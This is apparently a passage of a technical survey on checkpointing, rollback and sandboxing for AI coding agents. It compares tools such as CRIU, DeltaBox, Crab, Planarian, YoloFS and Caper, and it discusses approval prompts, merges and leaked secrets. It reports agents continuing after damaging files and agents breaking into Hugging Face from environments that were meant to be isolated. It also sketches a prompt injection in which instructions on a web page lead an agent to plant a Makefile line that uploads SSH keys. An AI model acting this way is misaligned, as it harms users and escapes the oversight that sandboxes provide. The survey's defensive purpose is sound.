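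A live model didn't repair the damage reliably. In a separate test on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, restoring the conversation and files was enough for 48% of tasks when the researchers replayed the recorded commands, but for only 34% when a live model continued the work. The model sometimes detected that something was missing, but its attempted fixes took the run further off course. In these tests, a crash removed the programs rather than leaving them running with old data. The results therefore don't measure the Python problem directly, but they show how often later steps need a program that is still running.

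Another solution is to have no running programs to save. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a system for training coding agents that forbids background processes. Each command must finish before the next one starts, so everything that lasts from one step to the next is on disk. But this means the agent can't leave a server running while it edits the code.

### Replay, CRIU, fork and virtual machine snapshots

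The simplest way to recover a program's state is to kill the program, restore the original files and run all the earlier commands again. *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that this needs no saved state but takes longer as the number of commands grows. It can also produce a different result if a command depends on the time or on a download, and it repeats requests to outside services.

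A development server rarely needs a full replay, because the developer can restart it once the files are restored. Saving a process is more useful when its memory took a long time to build, as with a Python session holding results that took an hour to compute, or a debugger paused at a bug that is hard to reproduce.

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) is a Linux tool that saves running processes to disk. It freezes a group of processes and records their memory, threads, process IDs and which files they have open. To restore them, it creates new processes with the same IDs, reopens the files by path and loads the memory. It doesn't save the contents of ordinary files, so another tool has to do that.

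CRIU takes longer the more memory a program uses. In tests by Xu and colleagues, saving and restoring took 0.06 seconds for a nearly empty process and 1.4 seconds for one with 2 GB of data. Many saves at once are much slower because they share a disk. Wu, Chang and colleagues found that 64 simultaneous saves of 1 GB each took 47 seconds. CRIU can reduce the work by saving only the memory pages (usually 4 KB blocks) that have changed since the last save. It can also restart a program immediately and load each page when the program first uses it.

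`fork`, the standard Linux call for duplicating a process, is a much faster way to make a copy. The kernel copies only the page tables, which record where the program's memory is. It applies copy-on-write to the memory pages themselves, so the two processes share them until one of them writes. A frozen copy can serve as a checkpoint, but it exists only in memory and is lost if the machine restarts. `fork` also copies only the thread that called it, so a lock held by another thread stays locked in the copy, with no thread to release it.

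*BunshinRL* (2026) extends the idea to all the processes in a container. It freezes them briefly, rebuilds them in a new container that shares their unchanged memory, and writes a durable copy to disk later. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) adds a similar operation to gVisor, so it doesn't require changes to the host's kernel.

A virtual machine snapshot saves the memory of the whole machine, including its kernel. Combined with a snapshot of the machine's disk, it restores everything inside the machine together, without anyone having to identify which programs matter. But it also saves a lot of unrelated data, and the machine normally has to pause. The slowest method Xu and colleagues tested, saving and restoring an ordinary Amazon cloud machine, took 353 seconds even with no added data.

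None of these methods can roll back the other end of a network connection. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes using CRIU and Podman, a container program similar to Docker, to save whole web browsers for training agents. The system closes existing connections during a restore so that each copy can open new ones. It also compares what the agent sees before and after the restore, but the paper cautions that a match doesn't prove the two states are identical.

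In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) compare many of these methods with their own system. The last four rows of the table show averages from their tests, and the other rows show ranges. CubeSandbox is a virtual machine sandbox from Tencent Cloud.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Files | Running programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | 100 ms–1 s | 100 ms–1 s | Yes | No |
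| Copy of the directory | 100 ms–10 s | 100 ms–10 s | Yes | No |
| Docker image of the container, then restart | 50 ms–10 s | 1–10 s | Yes | No |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s | Yes | No |
| Firecracker microVM snapshot | 200 ms–2 s | 120–700 ms | No | Yes |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms | Yes | Yes |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms | Yes | Yes |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | Yes | Yes |
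| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | Yes | Yes |

### Why a second is too slow

Faster checkpoints are needed for software that rolls back constantly, since a user who presses undo once an hour won't mind waiting a second.

In tree search, an agent tries several next steps from the same state, scores the results and returns to whichever state looks most promising. Dong and colleagues used searches of 30 rounds, which needed on average about 26 saves and 28 restores. At E2B's speeds, those saves and restores would take about 40 seconds in total. Recovering the states by replay, at an average of 14.2 seconds each, would take more than six minutes.

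On a selected set of Terminal-Bench tasks, Xu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had a success rate 20 percentage points higher when it could search from intermediate states than when it made two fresh attempts. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reports that its checkpoint tool Waypoint lets an agent match the results of 20 independent attempts in under ten minutes.

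Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts. At each training step, the system may start dozens of attempts from the same state. If the graphics processors (GPUs) have to wait for the sandboxes, the share of time they spend working is

```
(generation + training) / (sandbox creation + generation + training)
```

If creating the sandboxes takes as long as the other two steps together, expensive GPUs are idle half the time. Dong and colleagues timed the three steps separately and calculated that GPUs would be busy 95–97% of the time with DeltaBox, 66–67% with E2B and 47–57% with CubeSandbox. They didn't run a full training job to confirm this. Training systems can also prepare the next attempts while the GPUs are training, but those attempts then come from a slightly outdated model.

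### How DeltaBox saves only what changed

DeltaBox is fast because little changes from one step to the next. In the searches that Dong and colleagues analysed, each step changed on average 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

To checkpoint files, DeltaBox freezes the top OverlayFS layer and adds an empty one above it. OverlayFS normally fixes its list of layers when it is mounted, and if programs have files open, remounting can fail or leave them using the old layers. DeltaBox modifies OverlayFS so the list can change while programs are running. To restore a checkpoint, it switches back to the earlier list and adds a new empty layer.

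A program may still have a file open from before the switch. DeltaBox gives each arrangement of layers a version number and checks it the next time the program uses the file. If the number is out of date, DeltaBox looks the file up again in the current layers. Writes go to the new top layer, so they can't damage a saved checkpoint. If the rollback has removed the file, the program can keep using a private copy, but the file doesn't reappear under its old name.

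DeltaBox checkpoints memory with both `fork` and CRIU. It runs the agent's actions in a worker process inside the sandbox. When the worker finishes an action, it forks, and DeltaBox freezes the new copy as a template. CRIU then saves the template to disk in the background. To return to that checkpoint, DeltaBox kills the current worker and forks the template. The new worker continues from the instruction after the checkpoint.

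Templates use up memory as the search goes on. With no limit, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can therefore delete the templates it has used least recently and restore those checkpoints from CRIU's copy on disk.

Forking is safe only if the worker has a single thread. Software for calling language models usually keeps connections open and background threads running, so DeltaBox puts these in a separate proxy process that keeps running during a rollback. If other threads or child processes are still alive at a checkpoint, DeltaBox doesn't make a template and relies on CRIU, which can save all of them.

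### Restoring files and memory in the right order

DeltaBox saves a checkpoint only when the worker has finished its action and is waiting for the next command. No write is in progress then, so the saved files and memory come from the same moment. DeltaBox makes the checkpoint available only after registering both, so a crash during the save can't leave a mismatched pair for a later restore.

During a restore, DeltaBox can switch the file layers and fork the template at the same time, but it sends the new worker no commands until both are finished. In the Python example, this means the server could not import `forms.py` before the old version was back. A simpler combination of CRIU and copied files has to restore the files first, because CRIU can't reopen them until they are in place.

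### DeltaBox's measurements

Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on recorded tree searches over SWE-bench problems. A checkpoint took 10.83 ms but never delayed the agent, because DeltaBox made it while the model was generating its next reply. A restore took 1.86 ms on average from a template and 9.29 ms from CRIU's copy.

In a replay of 12 searches that included the model's original response times, saving and restoring took 39–51% of the total time with E2B and CubeSandbox, and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

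The comparison favours DeltaBox somewhat, because it restores less than the others. E2B and CubeSandbox restore a whole virtual machine, and E2B spends most of its restore time waiting for the agent to respond afterwards. DeltaBox keeps the machine running and restores only the worker and the files in the task's repository. It doesn't restore files elsewhere on the machine, so a package cache in the home directory would keep the agent's changes. That is probably a good trade-off for searching through possible bug fixes, but a slower snapshot of the whole machine would be better for a user who wants to undo everything an agent did to it.

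### Crab: saving less often

Crab saves less often instead of making each save more efficient. Many of an agent's steps only read files or search code, so they leave nothing new to save. But these steps can't be reliably identified from the text of a command. Of 12,483 shell commands that Wu, Chang and colleagues recorded, only 5.3% redirected output and 1% explicitly started something in the background, though any script could do either without the command showing it.

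Crab therefore watches what commands do to the system. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, to track changes to files. It also checks which processes have appeared or exited and which memory pages have changed. Crab doesn't need to save a program that starts and exits within one step.

Crab detects the end of a step when the agent sends a command's results to the model. While the model works on its reply, Crab saves the files, the processes, both or neither, using ZFS snapshots for files and CRIU for processes. If the reply arrives before the save is complete, Crab holds it back.

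With Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, Crab saved nothing after 87% of steps, only files after 5%, and files and processes after 8%. The researchers also checked its decisions on 2,063 steps from another agent's runs, which they had labelled by hand, and found that it hadn't missed a change. Even with one crash per task, runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs with no crashes or checkpoints. Saving everything after every step made Claude Code's tasks take up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared a machine.

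An agent that runs inside the sandbox is a problem because its memory changes at every step. Crab leaves the agent out of its checks, so a restore may bring back an agent that is a step or more behind the files. The agent then repeats earlier requests to the model, and Crab answers them from a log until the agent has caught up, without rerunning the old commands.

Rolling back can also be quicker than cleaning up. In one recorded task, an agent lost about three minutes because it couldn't kill a virtual machine program that was blocking a network port. Wu, Chang and colleagues replaced each of the agent's cleanup attempts on the recorded timeline with a one-second rollback, and estimated that the task would have taken 307 seconds instead of 434.

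Crab still takes 0.7 to 1 second to save a process, far longer than DeltaBox. But Crab works with existing agents and standard tools, whereas DeltaBox needs its own kernel module and an adapter for each agent system. The adapter for Codex took about 2,200 lines of code. Dong and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary, since a system could save both rarely and quickly. Daytona, a sandbox provider, says it is adapting Crab's method in its research projects.

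### Planarian: including a remote database

DeltaBox and Crab restore only what is inside the sandbox. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose checkpoints also cover some of the changes an agent makes outside it. Planarian runs commands in a Podman container and saves the processes with CRIU and the files with ZFS. It keeps the container frozen until both are saved, so neither can change in between.

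After a restore, CRIU treats all of a program's memory as changed, so the next save has to be a full one. A search that restores constantly would repeatedly have to make full saves. Planarian also fixes this problem, by clearing the kernel's change markers just before the restored program resumes and adjusting a timestamp that CRIU uses as a safety check. For a program with 8 GB of memory, this made the first save after a rollback 11 times faster.

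Planarian can't copy a database on someone else's server, so it records how to reverse each change. The agent reaches the database through an MCP server, and a proxy intercepts its requests. Before a request changes or deletes rows, the proxy saves the old values. It also records which rows the request adds. The proxy saves this information in the same database transaction as the change, so the change can't take effect without it. The proxy blocks any request it has no way to reverse.

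To roll back, Planarian stops the container, reverses the database changes from newest to oldest, restores the files and then restores the processes. Because the processes are restored last, a restored program can't run against the later version of the database. The agent keeps its conversation history, and Planarian gives it a description of its current state and of what happened on the abandoned attempt, so it can try something else.

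Saving state after each command or database request added 1–3% to the time agents needed for system administration, software configuration and database tasks. Podman's ordinary full snapshots added 20% for system administration and 59% for software configuration.

The database protection is narrow, however. The prototype handles SQL requests through one MCP server, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If the agent splits its work into parallel branches, a new branch can't use the proxy, because the new branch's changes could interfere with those of the original. The proxy also intercepts only requests sent through MCP. A script in a container with network access and the database password could connect to the database directly, and Planarian would have no record of what it changed.

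### The development server

When the agent removed the phone-number field, it left a development server running (effect 5). If the server ran in a sandbox that saves processes, the developer can remove it and free its port by returning to a checkpoint from before it started.

The developer may instead have had a server running in the sandbox before the agent began. Restoring files and memory together brings that server back with the original code both on disk and in memory. DeltaBox would have to use CRIU to restore the server, because it is a separate process, so the 1.86 ms figure wouldn't apply. Any browser connected to the server would probably have to reconnect. Restoring only the files and restarting the server would work just as well, unless its memory held something the developer wanted to keep.

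If the agent started a server on the host, no checkpoint of the sandbox includes it, and the developer still has to find and stop the process.

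## Who notices a mistake before the changes are accepted?

Working on a copy lets a developer discard a mistake, but only if they notice it while it is still in the copy. Suppose the agent with the phone-number task overwrites `.env` in a complete copy of the project. The original `.env` stays intact until the developer copies everything back an hour later and replaces it with the bad one. A filesystem that keeps every earlier state doesn't prevent this, because somebody has to decide that an earlier state was better.

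The user, the agent, or a program that checks whether each command reported an error can decide whether to accept the changes. They check different evidence, so they miss different mistakes.

### Exit codes

When a command ends, it returns a number called an exit code. By convention, zero means success and any other number means that something went wrong. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, describes a sandbox that uses this number to decide whether to roll back. It handles each command as follows:

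1. It compares the command with a set of rules. It blocks commands it classes as destructive, such as `rm -rf /`, and runs commands it classes as safe, such as `git status`, without further precautions.
2. For anything else, such as `pip install`, it first copies the project.
3. It runs the command.
4. If the exit code isn't zero, it restores the project from the copy and tells the agent that it has done so. If the exit code is zero, it deletes the copy and keeps the changes.

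Restoring the copy works well for commands that fail halfway. An installation that stops in the middle can leave a Python environment broken, and somebody would otherwise have to repair it by hand.

Yan tested a prototype on a Python project of about 250 MB, with 20 attempts in each of four categories. The sandbox ran all the safe commands, blocked all the forbidden ones, rolled back after every failure and kept every valid change. A `pip install` took 6.51 seconds in the sandbox instead of 4.69, mainly because the sandbox had to duplicate the project. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but those two times work out to about 39%. The test used a model with only about 26 million parameters, but this matters little for the rollbacks because the model doesn't control them.

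The perfect scores show that the sandbox follows its own rules, but not that those rules catch mistakes. The sandbox relies on exit codes, which indicate whether a command succeeded, not whether the user wanted it run. For example, `find . -name '*.py' -delete` returns zero after deleting every Python file in the project. The sandbox would treat this as a success and delete the copy, which may have held the only other version of those files. The same would happen after a command that overwrites `.env`.

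Even crashes can go undetected. If the agent runs `python migrate.py; echo done`, the shell returns the exit code of the last command, `echo`, which is zero even if `migrate.py` crashed.

A sandbox that discards changes whenever a command returns a non-zero code can also discard useful work. The search program `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, and test programs return a non-zero code when a test fails. If an agent edits a file and runs the tests in a single command, one failing test would make the sandbox discard the edit, even if one more line would have made the test pass.

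A harness could keep changes only when the tests pass, which checks more than whether a program crashed, but agents often write those tests themselves. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop features in stages, compares the agents' own tests with a hidden set. When a stage ended with the agent's tests passing, the code passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time, or 24.5% if the previous stage had failed. The failures were ordinary programming errors, not deleted files, but a rule that relied on the agent's tests would have kept them.

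### The agent as its own reviewer

In the 290 public reports, agents that damaged files usually carried on as if nothing had happened. This may be because they see only what a command prints. Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent would catch the damage if it also saw which files each command had changed.

The researchers built 11 small projects, each with a routine command that also does something destructive. The agent had to run a code formatter, for example, or clean up after a build. They hid the destructive part at four levels, from a script the agent could easily read to a compiled program with no source code.

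The researchers ran the tasks in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot CLI and Gemini CLI, and then in Claude Code with YoloFS. With YoloFS, after each command the agent received a summary of the files it had created, changed or deleted, and it could return to an earlier snapshot. The researchers didn't tell it to look for damage.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program, worked out what the program would do and asked the user before going ahead. Copilot also failed 10 and asked once. Gemini failed 9 and couldn't get the command to run in the other 2. Codex's sandbox blocked the command every time, and Codex then asked the user whether to rerun it outside the sandbox. That prompt showed the user the command but not its hidden effects, so Zhong and colleagues counted these cases as neither successes nor failures.

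With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it saw the changes and accepted them, though a user could still have rejected them.

| Where the destructive code was | Tasks | Agent reversed the damage | Agent accepted the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one readable script | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| In a script started by a Makefile (a file of build instructions) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
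| Behind a chain of three or more files | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| In a compiled program without source code | 3 | 2 | 1 |

One of the compiled programs was a linter, a tool that checks code for likely errors. After running it, the agent saw that the linter had deleted two files, remarked that this was unusual for a linting tool and went back to the previous snapshot. The agent had no source code to read, but it could spot the problem without any because linters aren't supposed to delete files.

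The agent did worse on a deployment script that anyone could read. The script copied the source code to a directory called `staging` and then deleted the original `src` directory. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. It also judged the new contents to be safe when an installation script replaced the project's `.env` and another settings file with production defaults. An agent might make the same mistake in the phone-number task if it saw `.env` in the list of changed files and assumed that the task required the change.

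How well the researchers hid the code therefore made little difference. The agent caught changes that clashed with the stated task and missed those that seemed to fit it. This limitation is serious because many of an agent's own mistakes come from taking the user's request too far, such as deleting too many files during a cleanup.

The information itself does seem to have made the difference in the other eight tasks. Claude Code and Copilot both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and without the summaries neither corrected any of the cases after the fact. But Zhong and colleagues kept the projects to between 10 and 41 lines of code so that the agent could easily inspect them and spot unexpected changes. Two missing files are easy to notice in a project that small, whereas an ordinary build can change thousands of files. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested, and they may be better at reading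 a script before running it.

### A second model that sees the effects

A later test with more tasks found more failures. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the YoloFS projects to 102 dangerous tasks. Each is paired with a safe one that has the same request, files and command, but in which the command runs a harmless tool. They compared six existing systems, including YoloFS and a Claude Code mode in which a model approves commands. Every system ended with a harmful result in at least 35.3% of the dangerous tasks, and the worst did so in 94.1%. For YoloFS, the figure presumably reflects the state the agent left before the user review that YoloFS depends on. The agent also used a different model than in the earlier test, GLM-5.3-Flash.

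Reading a command isn't enough to catch a mistake, because the same command can do different things in different workspaces. In a pair of twin cases from the paper, an agent proposes `make clean && make` in two workspaces. In one, the Makefile's cleaning step deletes the `build` directory. In the other, it deletes the source code and the git history. A reviewer who sees only the command has to approve both or reject both, and will be wrong about one of them.

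Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs a command before deciding whether to keep its changes. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network disabled and records what the command does. It condenses the record, often tens of kilobytes long, into a report of about 4 KB that lists lasting file changes, attempted connections and reads of protected files such as `.env`. A second model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the command's output. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and returns the reason to the agent.

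Caper allowed a harmful result in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the matching safe tasks. The second model hasn't been working on the task, which may make it less likely to accept a surprising result, but the experiment changed several things at once and doesn't isolate this effect. Caper also has to block network access or limit it to trusted sites, because restoring the container wouldn't retrieve anything the command had sent.

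### What users catch

To answer a permission prompt, a user has to predict what a command will do. Users often fail to catch dangerous commands, and they catch fewer as they see more prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid participants, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the participants refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

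The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer normally would. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews the agent's actions and users see far fewer prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but those commands looked dangerous. Auto mode was one of the six systems that did poorly in Wu and colleagues' test, in which harmless-looking commands started dangerous tools.

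If the agent's changes are reversible, the harness can let most commands run and show the user the result at the end. Zhong and colleagues counted how many interruptions this avoids on 112 routine tasks. Each task was a single operation, such as reading, moving or deleting a file. The path was inside the project, outside it, or went through a symbolic link.

| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini CLI |
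|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| User interactions per task | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Interactions per task inside the project | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

YoloFS prompted the user only about access to files outside the project, because the user could still reject changes inside it later. Codex interrupted the user just as rarely, but because its sandbox lets commands change the real project without asking.

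A program answered all the prompts in this test and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, so the figures measure how often a user would be interrupted, not how well they would decide. The 0.9 figure is also for Claude Code's older approval prompts, before auto mode became the default.

More importantly, the count includes only the moments when the agent couldn't continue without the user, so it leaves out the final review. If the user also reviewed the result of every task, YoloFS would need 1.4 interactions per task, more than plain Claude Code. Reviewing the result doesn't reduce the number of interactions for a single file operation, but in a longer session one review can replace dozens of prompts. For example, if the agent edits the same file ten times, then creates a temporary script, runs it and deletes it, a cautious harness might prompt the user a dozen times, while the review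 shows one changed file.

The user also has better evidence at the end, because they can see what the agent did instead of guessing what it will do. It is less certain that they use this evidence. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they look more carefully when the decisions are fewer and larger. But a user may reject a plan simply because they want a different feature. Neither Anthropic nor Zhong and colleagues measured how many mistakes people catch in a final review, and someone facing 4,000 changed lines may well accept them as automatically as they approved permission requests.

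Containment also reduces the number of approval prompts. Anthropic says its permission sandbox cut them by 84% in internal use, because commands that stay within the limits no longer need approval. But those commands change the real project, so the user can't simply reject their changes in a final review. Some actions, such as sending a password to a website, need a decision beforehand in any sandbox.

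### What a diff leaves out

Developers usually review an agent's work as a diff, a list of the lines it added and removed. For the phone-number task, `git diff` would show the edited source file. It wouldn't show the overwritten `.env`, because git ignores that file, or the missing database column, which isn't in a project file. New files appear only after someone adds them to git's index.

How much this matters depends on how the changes reach the base. With a worktree or a clone, the developer merges commits, so a damaged `.env` missing from the diff stays in the copy. With a bind mount, the damaged file is already in the real project, so a clean diff is misleading. YoloFS compares the agent's files with the originals whether or not git tracks them, so its review would include `.env`. The review also lists the file accesses that YoloFS blocked and those that the user permitted.

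A careful review involves more than reading the diff. McQuaid, who reviews all agent-written code locally before sharing it, may also edit it by hand, run it, ask another model to check it, or give the agent the error messages from automatic tests. How many of these steps McQuaid takes depends on how critical the code is and how well McQuaid knows it. McQuaid sometimes has several agents try different approaches to the same problem and throws away the least appealing results.

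### Merging the work of several agents

If the agents have worked on different problems, the developer will want to keep more than one result. BranchFS doesn't allow this, because accepting one branch invalidates its siblings. Git allows it, but has to combine changes that the agents made without knowing about each other's work.

Git often can't merge changes automatically. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merges for more than 107,000 pull requests by coding agents and found conflicts in 27.67% of them. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed merges of 747 pairs of pull requests that had been open at the same time. It found conflicts in 19.8% of pairs by the same agent and 41.7% of pairs by different agents. These conflicts take time to resolve, but they are fairly safe failures, because git stops and someone has to look at both versions.

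A merge without conflicts can be more dangerous. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks up prices in a database. One agent adds an in-memory cache of prices and makes the existing update function remove a price from the cache when that price changes. Another agent, working separately, adds a function that updates many prices in the database at once. Each version works on its own, and Git merges them without a conflict because the agents changed different lines. But the new function doesn't clear the cache, so when it lowers a price from 100 to 80, the program still charges 100.

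Xia and colleagues provoked such failures with 12 functions from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. A script changed how a function had to be called, for example by renaming it, while an agent wrote code that relied on the old version. In 105 of 108 runs (97%), the two changes merged without conflict, but the combined code failed. Telling the agent about the other change prevented the failure in 82% of runs.

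Such failures almost never occurred on real tasks. Agents separately carried out 417 pairs of changes taken from Django's history, and only 1 of 834 runs failed in this way. However, people had already reviewed and merged the pull requests behind these tasks, so developers may have removed any incompatibility before the study. The true rate for agents working side by side lies somewhere between two very different figures.

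Neither diff in the price example contains a mistake, so reviewing each one separately won't reveal the problem. The developer has to test them together. Before accepting either, they can merge both branches in a third worktree and run all the tests there. If the tests fail, they can delete that worktree, and the main branch is unchanged.

### Accepted files that run later

A sandbox limits the commands that the agent runs. It doesn't limit the commands that the user runs after accepting the agent's files, and many of the files in a project are there to be run. Docker lists several kinds that an agent could change and that start during normal work:

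| File | What starts it |
|---|---|
| Git hooks | A commit, a push or another git action |
| Build files, such as `Makefile` or `package.json` | Building the project or installing its dependencies |
| Settings for automatic jobs, such as `.github/workflows/` | A push to the server |
| Editor settings, such as `.vscode/tasks.json` | Opening the project |
| Settings for coding agents, such as `.claude/settings.json` | Using the agent, which can run hooks and startup commands |

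Suppose malicious instructions on a web page lead the agent to add a line to the Makefile that uploads the user's SSH keys. Inside the sandbox the line does nothing, because there are no keys there and the network is closed. The tests pass, and the developer accepts the branch and types `make`. The line now runs on the host with the developer's permissions and an open network connection, so it uploads the keys, and deleting the sandbox can't undo that.

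This can happen even when no one is attacking the agent. A cleanup script with a wrong path can be harmless in a container that has nothing at that path, but delete real files on the developer's machine.

A private clone closes one of these routes. Git doesn't include the hooks directory in commits, so when the developer fetches the agent's work, Git doesn't copy any hooks the agent added. But build files and editor settings are normally part of the project and are fetched with everything else. Docker therefore advises users to treat files from a sandbox like a pull request from an untrusted contributor and to review them before trusting them on the host.

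The order of the review steps matters because some common ways to review code can also run it. Opening the agent's branch in an editor may, depending on the editor's configuration, start a task from the branch's settings file before the developer has read any of the code. Looking at the diff first, in a terminal or on a website, avoids this. Running the build and tests inside the sandbox does too, as long as the developer remembers that a script can behave differently outside it.

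## What stays changed when the sandbox is thrown away?

Deleting the sandbox does not undo changes that a program inside it made to a shared directory, requests it sent to a server or information it passed to another agent. These take effect without anyone accepting them, so a review at the end comes too late to prevent them.

### The openings in a typical sandbox

An agent can't do much if it can't install packages, query a database or fetch code, so most sandboxes share something with the outside. The table lists the usual routes, using Docker's options. Other products have similar ones.

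| Route | What remains after the user deletes the sandbox | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|
| Mounted directory | Every edit, deletion and new file in it | Mounting it read-only (`:ro`), or copying the project in |
| The host's container service | Containers, images and volumes that the agent added, and the loss of any it deleted | Leaving out the Docker socket and running a separate Docker Engine in the sandbox |
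| Package cache | Added or altered packages, which other projects may use | Keeping the cache in a directory inside the sandbox |
| Database on the host | Changed rows and tables | Running a private database in the sandbox and blocking access to the host's |
| Published port | Whatever other programs stored or did after connecting | Leaving out `-p`, or limiting it to `127.0.0.1` |
| Credentials | Everything the agent did with them, and any copies it sent out | Leaving them out, or supplying narrow, short-lived ones |
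| Network | Changes to remote services, and copies of whatever the agent sent | `--network none`, or a list of approved addresses |
| Channel between agents | What the other agents have read, and the work they based on it | Separate directories and networks for each agent |

Some of these settings protect less than they appear to. A read-only mount stops the agent from changing files but not from reading them. Mounting the Docker socket read-only adds almost no protection, because this protects only the socket file, and the agent can still send Docker commands through it.

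Mounting the whole home directory lets the agent's tools find their settings, but it also exposes the user's files to the agent's mistakes. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent installing an MCP server corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, losing the configurations and tokens for all the user's servers. In another, an agent trying to fix a missing header file removed the entire toolchain, the programs that compile the code. A container would not have prevented either loss if those directories had been mounted in it.

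Projects share package caches to save time, but a shared cache can also spread damage. If a malicious package running in the sandbox alters a cached file, a later build on the host may use it, unless the package manager checks its cached files. Settings such as `npm_config_cache` and `PIP_CACHE_DIR` give the sandbox its own cache, but then everything has to be downloaded again. An overlay on top of the shared cache avoids the downloads and still lets the user discard the agent's changes.

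Databases are harder to isolate than directories because a program can reach them over the network or through a socket file. With Docker Desktop, for example, a program in a container can use the name `host.docker.internal` to reach the host and any database listening there. If a task needs real data, the developer can give the agent a read-only database account, though the agent can still copy what it reads.

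If the developer publishes port 3000 and opens the agent's application in a browser, the browser may store cookies and a service worker, a script that it keeps for that address. Deleting the container doesn't remove them, so they may interfere with the next application on port 3000. Docker also publishes ports on all the host's network addresses by default, which can let other people on the same network use the application.

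A credential gives the agent access to systems outside the sandbox. Deleting the sandbox removes the agent's copy of a token, but the token stays valid, as does any second token the agent created with it. A cloud server that the agent started also keeps running up charges. Hiding a secret from the agent prevents leaks but not misuse. For example, a developer can keep an SSH key on the host and forward login requests from the sandbox to the host. The agent never sees the key, but it can log in to the developer's servers while requests are being forwarded.

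Most tasks need some network access, so harnesses usually offer a list of approved addresses. The list controls where requests go but not what they do. An agent that can reach GitHub can read documentation, but it can also delete a repository if it has a token that permits it.

Network isolation can also fail. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July 2026 test in environments that were supposed to be isolated but weren't. Deleting those environments could not undo the effects on Hugging Face.

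### When agents talk to each other

Suppose one agent renames a function and leaves a note about it in a shared file. A second agent, in its own sandbox, reads the note and updates its code to use the new name. The developer then rejects the first agent's work and deletes its sandbox. This doesn't change the second agent's files, so its code now calls a function that doesn't exist.

Researchers who study crash recovery call this rollback propagation, and it is close to what Sun and colleagues call cascading aborts. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002), Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues define a set of saved states as consistent if every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. When a program rolls back to before it sent a message, the receiver has to roll back to before the message arrived. That may undo messages the receiver sent to other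 programs, which then have to roll back too. If each program saves its state on its own schedule, this "domino effect" can take the whole system back to the start.

One remedy in the survey is to coordinate the checkpoints so that they form a consistent state. For coding agents, this would mean putting agents that work together in one sandbox, or at least saving and restoring their sandboxes as a group. Agents that don't need to cooperate are easier to handle, because the developer can give them no shared files or network. Comments on a shared issue page and commits on a shared branch also count as messages.

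### Why a secret can't be unread

Copy-on-write does not keep a password secret, because a copy of the password opens the same account as the original. Reading the password also leaves its file unchanged, so a rollback has nothing to restore.

A secret can leave the sandbox even if the agent's commands have no network access. When the agent prints `.env`, the harness sends the output to the model, usually over its own connection to the provider's servers. It may also save the output in a transcript on the host. Deleting the sandbox doesn't remove either copy. Zhong and colleagues point out that agents can leak credentials shared with a sandbox even while the sandbox is active.

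The usual response to a leaked password or token is to change or revoke it, so that the recipient's copy no longer works. Revoking it doesn't reverse what someone has already done with it, and this approach doesn't work for information that is valuable in itself, such as a customer list or unreleased source code.

The user also has to know which credentials to replace. If the only record of what the agent read was in the sandbox, deleting the sandbox destroys that record, and the safe course is to replace every credential the agent could have read. A log stored outside the sandbox would reduce the number to replace.

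### Output that has to wait

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), a paper on databases, divides a system's actions into three kinds. "Unprotected" actions, such as writing a temporary file, don't need to be undone. The system must be able to undo "protected" actions, such as ordinary changes to a database. "Real" actions, such as dispensing cash, cannot be undone. Gray's illustration is Theseus, who found his way out of the Labyrinth by following the string he had unrolled on his way in, but could not undo killing the Minotaur.

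Elnozahy and colleagues describe what this means for programs that recover by returning to a checkpoint. They treat everything that can't roll back, including printers and cash machines, as a single process called the outside world. Before sending it a message, the system must make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends that message, whatever fails later. This is the output commit problem, which they credit to a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini. ("Commit" here means releasing output for good.)

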